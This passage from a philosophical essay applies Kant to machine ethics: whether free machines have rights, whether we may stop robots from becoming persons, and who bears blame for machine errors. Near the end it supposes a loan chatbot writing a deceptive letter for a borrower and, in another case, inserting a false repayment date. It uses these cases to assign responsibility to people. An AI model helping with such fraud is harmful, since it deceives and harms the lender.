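Wright argues that installing an ethical control system in a free machine would violate its right to freedom, but that a system enforcing only duties of right might not, since others may enforce these duties against anyone. The comparison is imperfect, because states usually enforce the law by threatening punishment, which leaves people able to break it. An implant that made a person unable to steal would be a much greater intrusion, even though nobody has a right to steal.

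White argues that we must grant rights to machines of the right kind, and even that morality requires us to create free machines. He takes up Powers's remark that machine ethicists are like new parents. Parents may be liable both for what their children do and for abusing them, and White wants engineers to be responsible for their machines in both ways. He agrees with Tonkens that building a machine that never does wrong is not a Kantian aim, but he concludes that machine ethics should question this aim.

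The comparison with parents answers part of Tonkens's objection. A couple may want a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, and they do not wrong the child unless they treat it merely as a farmhand. Likewise, engineers could build a free machine for a purpose and still respect it, although selling it would probably be incompatible with that respect. The comparison doesn't support White's claim that we have to build such machines, because people have no general duty to have children and a machine that is never built cannot be wronged.

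### Keeping robots from becoming persons

If we have no duty to create free machines, we may still ask whether we are allowed to prevent machines from becoming free. Benossi and Bernecker (2024) explain in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that people might want to do so because robots may become less useful as they become more capable, since it would be immoral to exploit a robot that had become a person.

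A chapter in Kim and Schönecker describes advantages of robots that are moral agents, which could nurse patients with highly infectious diseases or serve as impartial jurors. But if robots were moral agents, we would lose a workforce for jobs too dull, dirty or dangerous for human beings. The chapter concludes that we may prevent robots from becoming moral persons, because we can both conceive and will a world in which everyone does so. Doing the same to a child would be wrong, because a child already has a rational nature, at least potentially.

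Benossi and Bernecker think that robots don't deserve moral consideration even on two more generous views of who does. Wood extends moral consideration to beings with only some of the elements of a rational nature, including animals that have preferences and act on them. Korsgaard extends it to any being for which things can be good or bad.

Benossi and Bernecker's conclusion seems right for a machine that has none of these capacities, since preventing it from becoming a person only means not developing it further, which wrongs nobody. The conclusion would be less secure if a machine had begun to acquire them. Benossi and Bernecker say that even if a robot appeared to feel pain or desire, this would result from our programming, but that doesn't show that the robot lacks these capacities. The universal-law test doesn't settle the matter either, because the maxim can be described in more than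 one way. "I will stop robots from becoming persons" may pass, while "I will stop beings that are becoming persons" would fail because it covers children.

They think there are moral limits on how we may use robots. An army that sends autonomous robots to kill people may spare its own soldiers from trauma, but in their view it disregards the dignity of those it kills. They also think no one may use robots in ways that reduce other people to slavery.

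### Who is to blame

If a machine has no obligations, it cannot be blamed for violating one. Sanwoolu compares such a machine to banking software that accidentally overpays a customer and to a sniffer dog that misses a package of drugs. We can say that the software or the dog performed badly, and the results may be serious, but we blame neither.

Benossi and Bernecker consider a possible exception, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith and does so. If he had been about to decide against it, a device like the one in Scholten's gallows story would have forced him to kill Smith anyway. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible even though he could not have avoided the killing. Benossi and Bernecker infer that a robot without free will might be responsible too. But if Jones is responsible, it is because he made the decision himself.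 The example suggests that blame doesn't require alternatives, but it gives no reason to blame a machine that cannot make its own decisions in this sense.

The responsibility therefore has to lie with people. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks it probably belongs collectively to designers, companies or regulators. He notes that the opacity of language models makes it hard to trace an output to its source or anybody's intentions. But when responsibility is collective, each person can blame the others. On Kant's account of obligation, we should ask what each person could have done and what maxim they acted on. The answer depends on how the false letter came about.

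Suppose the borrower asks for a deceptive letter, and this time the chatbot writes it. She has lied to the lender just as much as if she had written every word herself. If the developers knew that their chatbot would help with fraud and released it anyway, they are to blame for that decision, but that does not reduce her guilt.

Suppose instead that she asks for an honest letter, the chatbot inserts a repayment date she cannot meet, and she sends the letter without reading it. She has been careless but has not lied. The developers are at fault if they found such errors in testing and ignored them, or if they didn't test the chatbot.

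The hardest case is an error that nobody could have foreseen. Since "ought" implies "can", nobody had a duty to prevent that error. But the developers knew they could not foresee everything their system would do, and they could still decide how people would use it. A company that lets an unpredictable system approve loans without supervision may be to blame for that decision, just as Kahn's debtor was at fault for squandering the money.

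Sometimes the lender will lose money even though everyone took reasonable care and no one wronged him. A court may still order the company to compensate him, because liability for a loss doesn't always depend on guilt.

The comparison between engineers and parents fails here. Parents become less responsible for a child's conduct as she becomes able to answer for it herself, but if a machine never becomes free, its makers and users cannot pass responsibility on to it, however competent it becomes. The chatbot may write to the lender that it is sorry and should have checked the date, but any real apology has to come from the people who built it or relied on it.
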